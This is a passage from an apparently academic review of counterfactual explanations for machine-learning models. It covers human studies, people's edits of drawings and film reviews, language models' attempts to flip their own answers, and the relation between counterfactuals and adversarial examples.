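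Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested explanations that language models wrote for their own answers. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", that needed some background knowledge. In the human study, 28 volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

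Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent with the explanations. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people to predict the model, but the evidence for this in human readers is weak. The gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of the gain would be about 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the gain.

Confidence rose much further, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. This gap is a problem for auditors, who may stop checking a model once its behaviour seems predictable. Hong and Roth describe cases where a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. In their example, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would predict that police officers are in danger.

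The results also varied with the way Hong and Roth built the changed questions. Each row of the table covers 100 questions.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added one or two supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
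| Rewritten freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten freely by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

With 100 questions per row, the differences between the gains could easily be due to chance, but the differences in starting accuracy are much larger. When the new question was almost a paraphrase of the old one, many people predicted the same answer and were right, so the explanation had little to add. When the change reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss, and the explanation often did not cover the condition that had changed. An auditor who tests only close variants may therefore overestimate how predictable a model is. Hong and Roth sorted the questions by type of change rather than by measured similarity, so their study cannot show which level of similarity makes the best test.

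They also asked language models to make the predictions. On average, explanations from three models raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. But on the questions that people had answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, which is not much better than chance when there are two possible answers. The larger gains are therefore a poor guide to how much explanations would help human auditors.

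### From experiments to real steps

In these studies, people's opinions did not consistently match their performance. The alien keepers performed differently but gave similar ratings. Hong and Roth's volunteers became far more confident but hardly more accurate. In the study by VanNostrand and colleagues, opinion and performance rose together, perhaps because people could check for themselves whether a value fell within a range. Even there, self-rated understanding and confidence accounted for only about 24 per cent of the variation in scores.

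Ratings can still reveal things that a game score misses. Langer and Valera's participants could see that a smaller loan was easy to ask for and still dislike the suggestion, which a test of whether they understood the advice would not have shown. Prediction tests measure something narrower still. A borrower might predict a lender's model perfectly but have no way to earn more, and a borrower might also follow good advice without knowing what the model would do in any other case.

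None of these experiments followed people who had received a real decision and then tried to change it. Singh and colleagues started with perceived actionability because measuring what people do in real decisions is much harder, and they call for studies of how well perceived actionability matches what people do. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) had already called for research on what actions people take after an explanation and how those actions affect them. Langer and Valera suspect that actionable advice would matter more to people who had really been refused. They also warn that someone who follows the advice and is refused again may react particularly badly.

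To test closeness this way, researchers would need to randomly assign refused applicants to receive either the closest valid advice or more distant advice. Otherwise, applicants who had nearly qualified would tend to receive closer advice and might have succeeded anyway. The researchers would then need to record who followed the advice, how much time and money it took, and what happened when they reapplied.

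## Counterfactuals that people make themselves

In the studies so far, participants judged or used counterfactuals that a program had chosen. If every option is a small change, participants cannot show that they would prefer a larger one. Researchers can remove this limit by having people make the counterfactuals themselves, giving them an input and a target label, letting them change whatever they like, and measuring how far the result is from the original. If people's edits stay close to the original, closeness reflects something about how people think an input should change. If people routinely go further, or change other things, a method that minimises distance produces explanations that people would not come up with.

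Editing a drawing or a text is also a small action, whereas a rating is an opinion. But the participants in these studies edited material that researchers gave them and were not trying to change a decision that affected them. Their edits are better evidence of what people consider a good change than of what people could do about such a decision.

### Correcting misread drawings

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi, Greene and Keane gave people and four algorithms the same images to edit. They trained one neural network to recognise handwritten digits and another to sort doodles into bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. Both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate. The researchers randomly picked 50 digits and 30 doodles that the networks had misclassified.

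Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and five more edited the doodles as a pilot. For each image, the students learned what it showed and what the program had called it, for example a 5 that the program had labelled as a 3. They then had to use a pen, an eraser and a reset button to change the image so that the program could label it correctly. Half of the digit group were told to make the smallest possible changes.

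Of the four algorithms, Min-Edit is the nearest-input search that Wachter and colleagues proposed. CEM-PN and VLK are also designed to keep the result similar to real training images, and VLK pulls it towards typical examples of the target class. Revise searches among images that a generative network can produce, so it may redraw the whole picture. The table shows how much each method changed the digits compared with people, and the networks' confidence in the new labels, where 1 is certainty.

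| Editor | Pixel change to digits, compared with people | Confidence, digits | Confidence, doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | Smaller | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CEM-PN | Smaller | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| VLK | Smaller | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Revise | Larger on one measure, similar on the other | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| People | n/a | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Students told to make the smallest possible changes made smaller edits than the other students, but their edits were still larger than those of Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK.

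For the main comparison, Delaney and colleagues averaged everyone's edits to each image. An average image is never farther from the original than the separate edits are on average, so averaging cannot have exaggerated the size of people's edits. It may have made the edits look more typical, though, because it smooths out individual quirks.

The task itself gave people reasons to make large edits. The students worked with a pen and an eraser, so they couldn't shift hundreds of pixels by a faint shade of grey, as a program can. They also had to guess how much change the network needed because they got no feedback from it, while Min-Edit could check the network's output throughout its search. It was sensible to go well past the minimum, much as readers in the study by VanNostrand and colleagues looked for "wiggle room". The larger edits may therefore reflect caution as well as a view of what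 a good counterfactual looks like.

Caution could also explain some of the difference in confidence, but a large edit is not enough to make an image typical, because Revise changed the digits at least as much as people did and ended with the lowest confidence. On other measures of typicality, people had a small lead or none. When the researchers used the edited digits to train a simple classifier, people's edits were barely more useful than VLK's. VLK and Revise both scored better than people on how well an image fits among its nearest neighbours in the data, for both digits and doodles.

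The doodles show more clearly what people were doing. One was a helicopter that the network had labelled as a mushroom, and the students added rotor blades. Three of the algorithms changed a few pixels imperceptibly, and Revise found no counterfactual. Another doodle, also labelled as a mushroom, was a pizza left unfinished because the people who drew the original doodles had only 20 seconds each. The students filled in the missing parts. These are good examples, but five students are too few to measure much.

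The students could add or erase pixels but mostly added them. Delaney and colleagues connect this with a finding from the psychology of reasoning, discussed by Byrne (2019) in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that people imagining how things could have been different tend to add something instead of taking something away. Byrne argues that such findings should guide the design of explanations, because some counterfactuals help people understand more than others do. Edit distance counts an added word and a deleted word equally, so it cannot reflect this preference. Martens and Provost's method for web pages goes against it, since it only removes words. However, the drawings are weak evidence for a general habit, because unfinished doodles invite additions.

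### Minimal differences in which space?

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people do look for minimal differences, but in a semantic space rather than in pixels. This would preserve Lewis's idea of the nearest possible world and change only the measure of nearness. It would also be a strong psychological argument for scoring counterfactuals with embeddings. The rotor blades make the idea attractive because, if the drawing is a list of parts, the helicopter gained one part and kept the others, even though the new strokes cover many pixels.

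Their measurements do not test the conclusion about minimal differences, however. They used a score called Grad-Cos, which treats two images as similar if training on either one would adjust the network's weights in a similar direction. On this score, people's edits were more similar than any algorithm's to prototypes of the target class, meaning its most typical examples. Testing the conclusion would require measuring how much the edits differed from the original image.

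If the network's internal space were a line, with the original doodle at 0 and a typical helicopter at 10, a program might move the doodle to 1 and a person might move it to 8. The person's edit would be closer to the typical helicopter but eight times as far from the original. Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a person's edit could be closer than the program's to both the original and the typical helicopter. Researchers would have to compare each edit with its original in the same space to find out, but neither the paper nor its appendices report that comparison. The appendix on the user study gives only pixel distances for the two groups of students.

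Researchers would also have to decide whose semantic space to use. The student knew that the doodle was a helicopter, so adding rotor blades did not change what it depicted, but the network's output changed from one kind of object to another. An embedding taken from that network might therefore place the two drawings far apart, even though a person would see only a small correction.

The students were also correcting a mistake, which gave them little reason to stay close to the original. A badly drawn 5 keeps improving as it comes to look more like a standard 5, and a long stroke takes hardly more effort than a short one. For the payroll applicant, by contrast, becoming a typical successful applicant could take years. The students were also told to help the program, and someone teaching a program to recognise a 5 would naturally show it a clear one. A later journal version of *Counterfactual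 Explanations for Misclassified Images* proposes that people and algorithms differ because of "explanation goals".

The advantage of the closest mixtures in Kuhl and colleagues' alien game suggests that people may also learn more from a different kind of counterfactual than the kind they make themselves.

### Rewriting reviews to say the opposite

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. Workers had to keep the reviews coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each of 2,500 reviews, taking roughly five minutes per review. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2 per cent, mostly because the verdict had not changed or the text was spam.

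These revisions are counterfactuals for a human reader, because the workers were not trying to change any model's output. Kaushik and colleagues wanted examples that would train classifiers to rely on opinion instead of incidental features such as a film's genre.

They found eight common kinds of edit. Some were simple swaps, such as "fascinating" to "expected". Others kept nearly all the original words but undermined them. One worker changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" and added "(who are they kidding?)". A third changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" and "worst" to "wildest". None of the eight consists mainly of deleting words, which fits Byrne's point about additions.

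Encoders register changes like the new star rating weakly. Changing "3 stars" to "4 stars" might get much the same similarity score as changing it to "8 stars", although only the second would make a bad review good. In a second task, workers edited one of two sentences to change how they relate. Common edits included changing numbers and removing a negation, as when "The man has no glasses" became "The man wears glasses". People asked for minimal changes of meaning thus often make the changes that encoders handle worst.

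Two people rarely made the same minimal edit. Kaushik and colleagues recorded the positions in each review where a worker had replaced or inserted text, then divided the number of positions that both workers had changed by the number that at least one had changed. This overlap was 25.5 per cent overall, and it fell from 41.6 per cent for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2 per cent for the longest reviews. The measure overstates agreement in one respect, because two workers who changed the same word may have replaced it with different words.

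Barring ties, a distance score always identifies one edit as the closest. The workers' disagreement suggests that a reader would often accept several edits as equally minimal, particularly in a long text. Small differences in similarity between these edits may not reflect anything people notice.

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) compares edits made by its search method, MiCE, with human edits to 76 film reviews. People changed about 15 per cent of the words and MiCE about 18 per cent, but they generally changed different parts of the text.

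People changed images much more than most algorithms did, but this was not true of film reviews. Part of the reason is probably that a single pixel means nothing to a viewer, so a recognisable edit has to change many pixels, while changing one word can reverse a review's verdict. Counting words is therefore a better rough guide to the size of a meaningful change than counting pixels, although it doesn't show which words a person would choose.

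### When people and models disagree about the change

The workers' revisions reversed the verdict for human readers but often not for a classifier. Kaushik and colleagues trained simple linear models on original reviews. These models labelled about 80 per cent of other original reviews correctly but only 51 per cent of revised ones, about the same as guessing. They had learned to treat words such as "romantic" as positive and "horror" as negative, and the workers had not changed these words. The accuracy of BERT, a larger language model, fell much less, from 87.4 per cent on original reviews to 82.2 per cent on revised ones.

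The edit a person would make can therefore differ from the one needed to explain the model. For the linear models, an accurate explanation might have to replace "horror", which would help a developer but not a reviewer. Human edits are a reasonable standard for whether a change makes sense to people, but a poor one for faithfulness, since the workers had no information about any model.

Counterfactuals written by people are an imperfect standard even for human meaning. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers may rely on simple patterns when they make minimal edits, and so change only a few of the features that matter. The film reviews show signs of this. The words workers most often removed included "bad" and "worst", and those they most often inserted included "great" and "best". BERT could also tell revised reviews from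 original ones 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A program can also keep a text too close to the original. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits of sexist and hateful posts with edits by ChatGPT, Flan-T5 (an openly available language model) and Polyjuice. One post read "I do not like female engineering teachers". Polyjuice replaced "engineering" with "managers", which broke the grammar and left the sexism in place. ChatGPT wrote "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers". The Polyjuice version changes far fewer words, and an encoder might well score it as closer to the original, but it would be useless to an author who wanted to remove the offensive content.

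Sen and colleagues tested the edits as training data for classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. Human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and automated edits worked best for sexism. Overall, ChatGPT's edits were almost as effective as human ones. The other two programs did worse, which the researchers think is because their edits often changed too little to alter the label a person would give. The researchers had assumed that every automated edit changed the label, whereas the human edits had been checked for this, which may explain some of the weaker results.

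Researchers could use the film reviews to test semantic closeness more directly. For each review, they could collect several edits, including one made by a worker, that change the same number of words and reverse the verdict for human readers. If an encoder usually placed the worker's edit nearest to the original, semantic similarity would capture something about human choices that a word count misses. The revised reviews and the students' drawings are both public, so much of the material already exists.

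Asking workers to edit other people's reviews would still test what people regard as a small change. A worker can raise a film's rating from 3 stars to 8 in a few seconds because the opinion belongs to someone else. The reviewer who disliked the film could make the same edit but would not want to publish it. A study of actionability would have to ask people to revise their own rejected comments until they were willing to post them.

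## Tests of similarity against flip rate in language models

A language model, unlike the crowd workers who rewrote film reviews, can write a counterfactual for its own answer and then classify the result. Researchers can therefore easily check whether an edit changes the model's answer, and whether the edits that score highest on similarity are the ones that change it.

### A model tries to change its own answer

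In the test, a model classifies a text, then edits it to try to change its own answer. The model then classifies the edited text without seeing the earlier steps. The flip rate is the share of edits that change the answer.

Kalyvas and colleagues ran this test on ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. In their example, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising".

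The other task used e-SNLI, a collection of short sentence pairs, and asked whether one sentence follows from the other. In the illustration, a model answers that "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside", then reverses its answer when "An animal" becomes "A cat". The first answer is wrong, since the animal need not be a dog, but the flip still counts because the test compares the model's two answers only with each other.

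Larger models flipped their answers far more often. Across all combinations of model, task and prompt, the rank correlation (which compares orderings instead of values) between size and flip rate was 0.87. Flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The correlation between size and semantic similarity, measured as the cosine between MPNet embeddings, was only 0.16.

### Opposite rankings on two tasks

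The correlation with similarity is weak overall but differs between the tasks. The table gives the results for the plainest prompt, which asked only for a minimal edit.

| Model | Reviews: similarity | Reviews: flip rate | e-SNLI: similarity | e-SNLI: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.607 | 3% | 0.784 | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 0.852 | 44% | 0.876 | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 0.930 | 80% | 0.766 | 65% |
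| Llama 70B | 0.974 | 82% | 0.735 | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.860 | 17% | 0.726 | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.917 | 22% | 0.692 | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.925 | 65% | 0.750 | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.966 | 81% | 0.725 | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.944 | 92% | 0.700 | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 0.965 | 94% | 0.715 | 94% |

Kalyvas and colleagues correlate each measure with model size, but their figures also allow a direct comparison of similarity with flip rate. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between similarity and flip rate is about +0.87 on film reviews and −0.61 on e-SNLI. Choosing a model for e-SNLI by similarity would mean choosing Llama 3B, which has the lowest flip rate. Qwen 32B has the highest flip rate but ranks second from last in similarity.

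These correlations are simple calculations across ten closely related models, so they are weak evidence. Without the two smallest Llama models, the correlation is still 0.81 for reviews but shrinks to −0.24 for e-SNLI. The positive correlation on reviews is therefore fairly robust, while the negative one on e-SNLI depends heavily on those two weak models, which had the highest similarity and the lowest flip rates.

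On reviews, where the correlation between similarity and flip rate is positive, similarity identified the models that could not do the task at all but did little to separate the competent ones. Among the five models with flip rates of about 80 per cent or more, the correlation is only 0.20.

All of these figures are also averages for whole models, so they don't show whether, among several edits by the same model to the same review, the more similar ones are more likely to work. The more similar edits may well be less likely to work, because an edit that barely changes the text is less likely to change the answer, and an edit that changes nothing has a similarity of 1 and never works.

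The smallest Llama model came close to that extreme on film reviews. With a different prompt, which had it name the important words before editing, its similarity score rose from 0.607 to 0.879 but its flip rate rose only from 3.0 to 3.5 per cent, so a researcher looking at similarity alone would have reported a large improvement.

### Why reviews score higher

Most models scored above 0.9 for similarity on film reviews and between 0.7 and 0.8 on e-SNLI. Text length is a likely reason, since changing a few words tends to lower the similarity score less in a long text, and a film review can run to hundreds of words while an e-SNLI sentence may have five.

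But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the models did not always change a smaller share of the reviews. By edit distance, Qwen 32B changed about 26 per cent of the text on reviews and 27 per cent on e-SNLI, yet its similarity was 0.944 on reviews and 0.700 on e-SNLI. Qwen 7B changed a smaller share of the text on e-SNLI than on reviews, yet its similarity was still lower on e-SNLI.

Length may also matter because a long review mentions its film, plot and actors many times, so an encoder can still detect the subject after a quarter of the text has changed. In a five-word sentence, replacing "animal" with "cat" changes what it is about. Kalyvas and colleagues instead point to the kind of edit each task needs. Swapping opinion words is often enough to reverse a review's sentiment, whereas changing whether one sentence follows from another tends to require a new object, action or relation.

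Their data cannot separate the two explanations because length and task changed together. Either way, a fixed similarity threshold would mislead. A threshold of 0.9 would accept the average edit of seven of the ten models on reviews, including Qwen 3B, which had a flip rate of 22 per cent. It would reject the average edit of every model on e-SNLI, including the two with flip rates of about 95 per cent.

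### Edits to the words that people marked

Both datasets come with passages that human annotators marked as evidence for the correct label. Kalyvas and colleagues used these to build a measure called evidence-supported modification precision, the share of a model's edits that fall inside the marked passages. If a model changes ten words and four are in marked passages, it scores 0.4.

This score is meant to measure whether an edit is in a sensible place, which similarity does not capture. But it depends only on where the edit falls, so replacing "dull" with "boring" gets the maximum score. It also needs a baseline, because random edits would score 0.4 on a text where annotators had marked 40 per cent of the words.

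Larger models tended to have higher precision scores (the rank correlation with size was 0.78), so the models that succeeded more often also tended to edit where people would look. However, precision and flip rate can diverge, as the prompt that asked for important words shows. With this prompt, the model lists the words that caused its answer, such as "dull", "predictable" and "failed", and may then change only those. Precision rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the plain prompt, from 0.40 to 0.46 on average.

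The prompt itself produces part of that increase, because it lets the model change only the words it names as reasons, and these are the kind of words that annotators mark. But if other parts of the text also contributed to the answer, the permitted edits may not be enough to change it. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the resulting explanations may reflect the structure of the prompt more than how the model decides.

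They also say that this prompt lowers the flip rate, but their tables only partly support this. Compared with the plain prompt, the flip rate fell in 9 of 20 cases and rose in 11, and the average went up by about one percentage point. The drops were mostly in the more capable models, and the three largest Qwen models flipped less often on both tasks. Compared with a third prompt, which kept the original classification in the conversation while the model wrote its edit, the flip rate fell in 13 of 20 cases.

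On e-SNLI, asking for important words also moved the two measures of closeness in opposite directions for most models. Compared with the plain prompt, seven of the ten models changed less of the text, but nine of the ten had lower semantic similarity, probably because the models were now changing the words that carried most of the meaning. If so, the lower similarity indicates that the edits were better targeted.

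### Changing the answer or staying close

To check whether a model's edit is minimal, researchers have to find the smallest edit that would have changed the model's answer. Free text allows too many possible edits to check them all. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by describing people and houses using two to four features, each with a limited set of values. They collected a model's answer for every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 in each dataset, so they could look up the nearest combination with a different answer.

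Seven models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. They then revised each case to change their own answer. One prompt allowed any change, while the other requested the smallest change that would work and included an explanation of how the researchers would measure it.

The table shows averages for the seven models. Overshoot is how much farther a successful edit went than the nearest case that would have worked, as a share of the greatest possible distance.

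| Task | Flip rate, any change | Overshoot, any change | Flip rate, smallest change | Overshoot, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 13% | 36% | 2% |
| House prices | 96% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 36% | 27% | 2% |

When the models could choose any change to the input, they nearly always changed their answer, but the changes were much larger than necessary. In 46 per cent of cases where it had to raise a house's price above the threshold, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with four floors, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to flip their answer. They found the exact nearest counterfactual 2.9 per cent of the time without that request and 14.9 per cent of the time with it.

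The small overshoot under the second prompt makes the models look better than they are, because it counts only successful edits, and a small edit succeeds mainly when the original case was already close to the decision boundary. A similarity score that ignored whether the edit flipped the prediction would be even more misleading, since it would rank the second prompt far above the first even though most of the second prompt's edits failed.

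The conflict between changing the answer and keeping the edit small does not depend on the choice of distance. Mayne and colleagues tried four measures with Llama 3.3 70B, including the cosine distance between MPNet embeddings. Every unrestricted edit changed the answer, but by the MPNet measure these edits overshot by 58 per cent on average. When asked for minimal edits, the model changed the answer 12 per cent of the time and overshot by 13 per cent. The paper labels these results as house prices, but one row matches its income results. The texts were short lists of feature values, which suit MPNet poorly because its embeddings change little when numbers change.

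The failures do not seem to come from unstable answers or bad arithmetic. Of Llama's failed edits, 91 per cent failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. The o3 model always identified which of four cases was nearest to a given one, but it changed its answer with a minimal edit only 32 to 50 per cent of the time.

The models seem to lack a working understanding of their own behaviour. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1, Mayne and colleagues found that the model never explicitly tried to predict what it would say about the revised house, and wrote as if some other system would decide. Instructing it to make such predictions raised its flip rate only from 21 to 23 per cent.

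### The same edit in a fresh conversation

A user who asks a chatbot for an edit will probably ask in the same conversation whether the new version passes. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that the answer can differ from the one given in a fresh session. They tested seven open models on six datasets, classifying each edit both with and without the earlier exchange in the context.

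The gap was widest for school maths problems, where the model had to revise a problem so that its answer became a given number. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B was asked to change the answer to a problem about a box of sweets from 16 to 25. It changed a weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model never reached the target in a fresh session but appeared to do so 86 per cent of the time when the earlier conversation was still in its context, presumably because it was repeating the number it had been asked for.

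The bias sometimes ran the other way. In hypothetical decisions, such as those about loans or medical treatment, Llama 3.3 70B reached the target 90 per cent of the time in a fresh session and 77 per cent when it had access to the earlier conversation. The fresh-session rate is the relevant one for someone revising an application, because the system making the decision will not have access to that conversation.

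The decisions dataset also shows that closeness and success can be only loosely related. Four models succeeded with 84 to 86 per cent of their edits, but the average distance of those successful edits ranged from 14 to 32 per cent of the text. Edits to short film reviews were among the largest in the study, and most models succeeded with more than 80 per cent of them. The maths edits were often tiny, and nearly all failed.

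In the main table of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model in each family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, including all six for Llama. The table does not support their statement that smaller models tended to succeed more often, which would contradict Kalyvas and colleagues. Asking models to identify the important words first also had mixed effects in this study, raising Mistral's success on the maths problems from 0 to 72 per cent but cutting Llama 70B's on the decisions from 90 to 47 per cent.

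### Newer models

The models in these studies are well behind the best current ones. Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 date from 2024, and the most recent model that Mayne and colleagues tested was o3, from April 2025. If flip rates keep rising with size and training, some of the failures may already be absent from newer models.

The closest recent test suggests they have not disappeared entirely. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked 18 models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, one of which was to write an edit that would change their answer. They scored each model against a simple rule based on its usual behaviour, with 0 meaning no better than the rule and 1 being the maximum. The best overall score was 0.147, and more capable models did not always do better on individual tasks.

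In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a maths problem. Adding a short misleading statement to the problem changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten attempts by GPT-5.5 and in all ten by Gemini. When asked beforehand, both models predicted that the addition would not change their answer. Predicting the effect of someone else's edit is a slightly different skill from writing one, but a model that cannot make such predictions has to write its own edits partly by guesswork.

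*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model explained its answers in words, and five other models used the explanations to predict its answers to real cases that differed from the originals in at most two features. With the explanations, the predictors achieved between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement, but between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Accuracy rose with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models, so the strong effect of size that Kalyvas and colleagues found may level off.

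None of these newer studies compares semantic similarity with flip rate. The comparison would be easy to repeat on current models, since it needs only their answers and an encoder. Comparing many edits by the same model to the same text would be more informative than comparing one average per model.

A system can also test an edit directly instead of relying on a model's guess about itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes letting a model send the changed prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer. Zeng and colleagues did something similar when they built training examples, sending failed edits back for revision until one worked or they gave up. A service that offered counterfactuals to the public could test its edits too and show only those that worked.

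### Why a flip is necessary but not enough

An edit that leaves the decision unchanged is useless to someone who wants a different decision, however similar it is to the original and however easy to carry out, so in this sense a flip is necessary for actionability. An auditor may still learn something from an edit that doesn't flip the decision. In fairness to similarity, nobody designed it to detect flips, because a counterfactual search already requires them.

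That defence affects how researchers report their results. If they average similarity over every edit, including those that failed to change the answer, a method can improve its score by making smaller edits. The average is more informative when it covers only edits that changed the answer and is reported with the flip rate. Since models succeed on different texts, a fair comparison would also use the texts on which all of them succeeded.

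A single flip may also be due to chance, because many language models can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses before and after each edit. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a function in a user's program in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 of 30. This example supports similarity as a proxy for actionability, since the edit is tiny, works reliably, and takes a programmer a few seconds.

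A flip does not show that a person could act on the change. o3's edit, which made the house enormous, also changed the answer, but it is of little use to a homeowner who wants a higher valuation. A flip also does not establish that the edited words were the reason for the model's answer.

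## Cases where a close edit misleads about what a model relies on

An edit that flips a model's output proves only that the model gives a different output for that exact input. People usually also want to conclude that the model relied on the part that changed and that similar changes would have similar effects. That inference can be weak. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The network gave all three results a very high probability of being a 7. One image was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like an image made to fool the network, and the third looked much more like a real 7.

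The three edits score equally on flip rate. The first, in which a viewer can hardly see a change, scores best on closeness. The third scores best on plausibility, but a second network helped to draw it. None of these measures establishes which image best reflects how the classifier tells a 9 from a 7.

### Edits that nobody would count as a reason

The almost invisible edit resembles an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that finding an adversarial example and finding a nearest counterfactual are the same problem, since both require changing the output while changing the input as little as possible. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating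 the two are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

Wachter and colleagues recognised that adversarial images overlap with counterfactual explanations, but gave two reasons why they differ from good explanations. The usual distance measures spread a tiny change over many pixels, and the resulting images do not come from a possible world. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. They cite work by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network misclassify an image, so a change confined to one place can still fail to explain the classification. Other researchers printed adversarial images and photographed them with poor cameras, and networks still misclassified them, which shows that such inputs can exist in the actual world.

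Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the inputs mean. Income and age mean something to a loan applicant, so a change in either can count as a reason, even a bad one, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to a viewer and so cannot explain why a network labelled a picture "building". If they are right, using a semantic distance would not be enough, because the search would still edit pixels. Researchers would need to find meaningful units inside the network, such as a neuron that responds to hubcaps (Browne and Swift's hypothetical example). Text probably has less of this problem, since a word usually means something to a reader.

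Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, instead distinguishes the two by misclassification. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. He imagines a classifier that is always right. If a search started from a picture of a 3 and found the nearest picture that the classifier calls a 9, that picture would really show a 9. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same thing.

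A simple check is to ask people what the edited input shows. If they still see a 9 where the network outputs 7, the edit has exposed a mistake by the network and is little help in explaining how nines differ from sevens.

Freiesleben also explains why searches for the nearest counterfactual to an image so often find a misclassified image. Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images from different classes lie far apart. An image that is very close to a 9 but gets the label 7 is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the network's labels for such images are unreliable. Models trained on loan data, which has few columns, tend to extrapolate better.

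The check needs a correct answer to compare with. Browne and Swift note that a loan decision has no correct answer independent of the model, because the model's output determines what happens. Freiesleben's own loan example avoids this difficulty because the applicant lies, getting the loan by declaring two more pets than she has. Nothing about her has changed, so the model should not have changed its decision.

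Even so, the pets edit is accurate about the model, which does respond to the number of pets. The same may be true of some adversarial images. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that these images exploit patterns that predict the right label in the training data but that people do not use. If so, an edit can look meaningless to a person and still identify something the model relies on. It would mislead only someone who assumed the model uses the same patterns as people.

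### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

A model gives an output for every possible input, including combinations of features absent from its training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a test for whether real data support a counterfactual. They call it justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model classifies correctly, with the model's output unchanged along the path. In practice they look for a chain of small steps. An unjustified counterfactual is in an isolated region, where the output may be an accident of how the model fills gaps in its data. As an example of the danger, they describe a doctor whose diagnostic tool gives an explanation that isn't based on any existing medical case.

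Laugel and colleagues looked for such pockets by drawing a region around each input that reached to the nearest correctly classified training example with the other label. They filled the region with random points, grouped neighbouring points that had the other label, and searched outward for training examples that each group could connect to.

| Data | Type of model | Inputs with an unjustified pocket nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified |
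|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | Random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial data) | Random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston house prices | Random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston house prices | Support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% |
| Criminal reoffending | Random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

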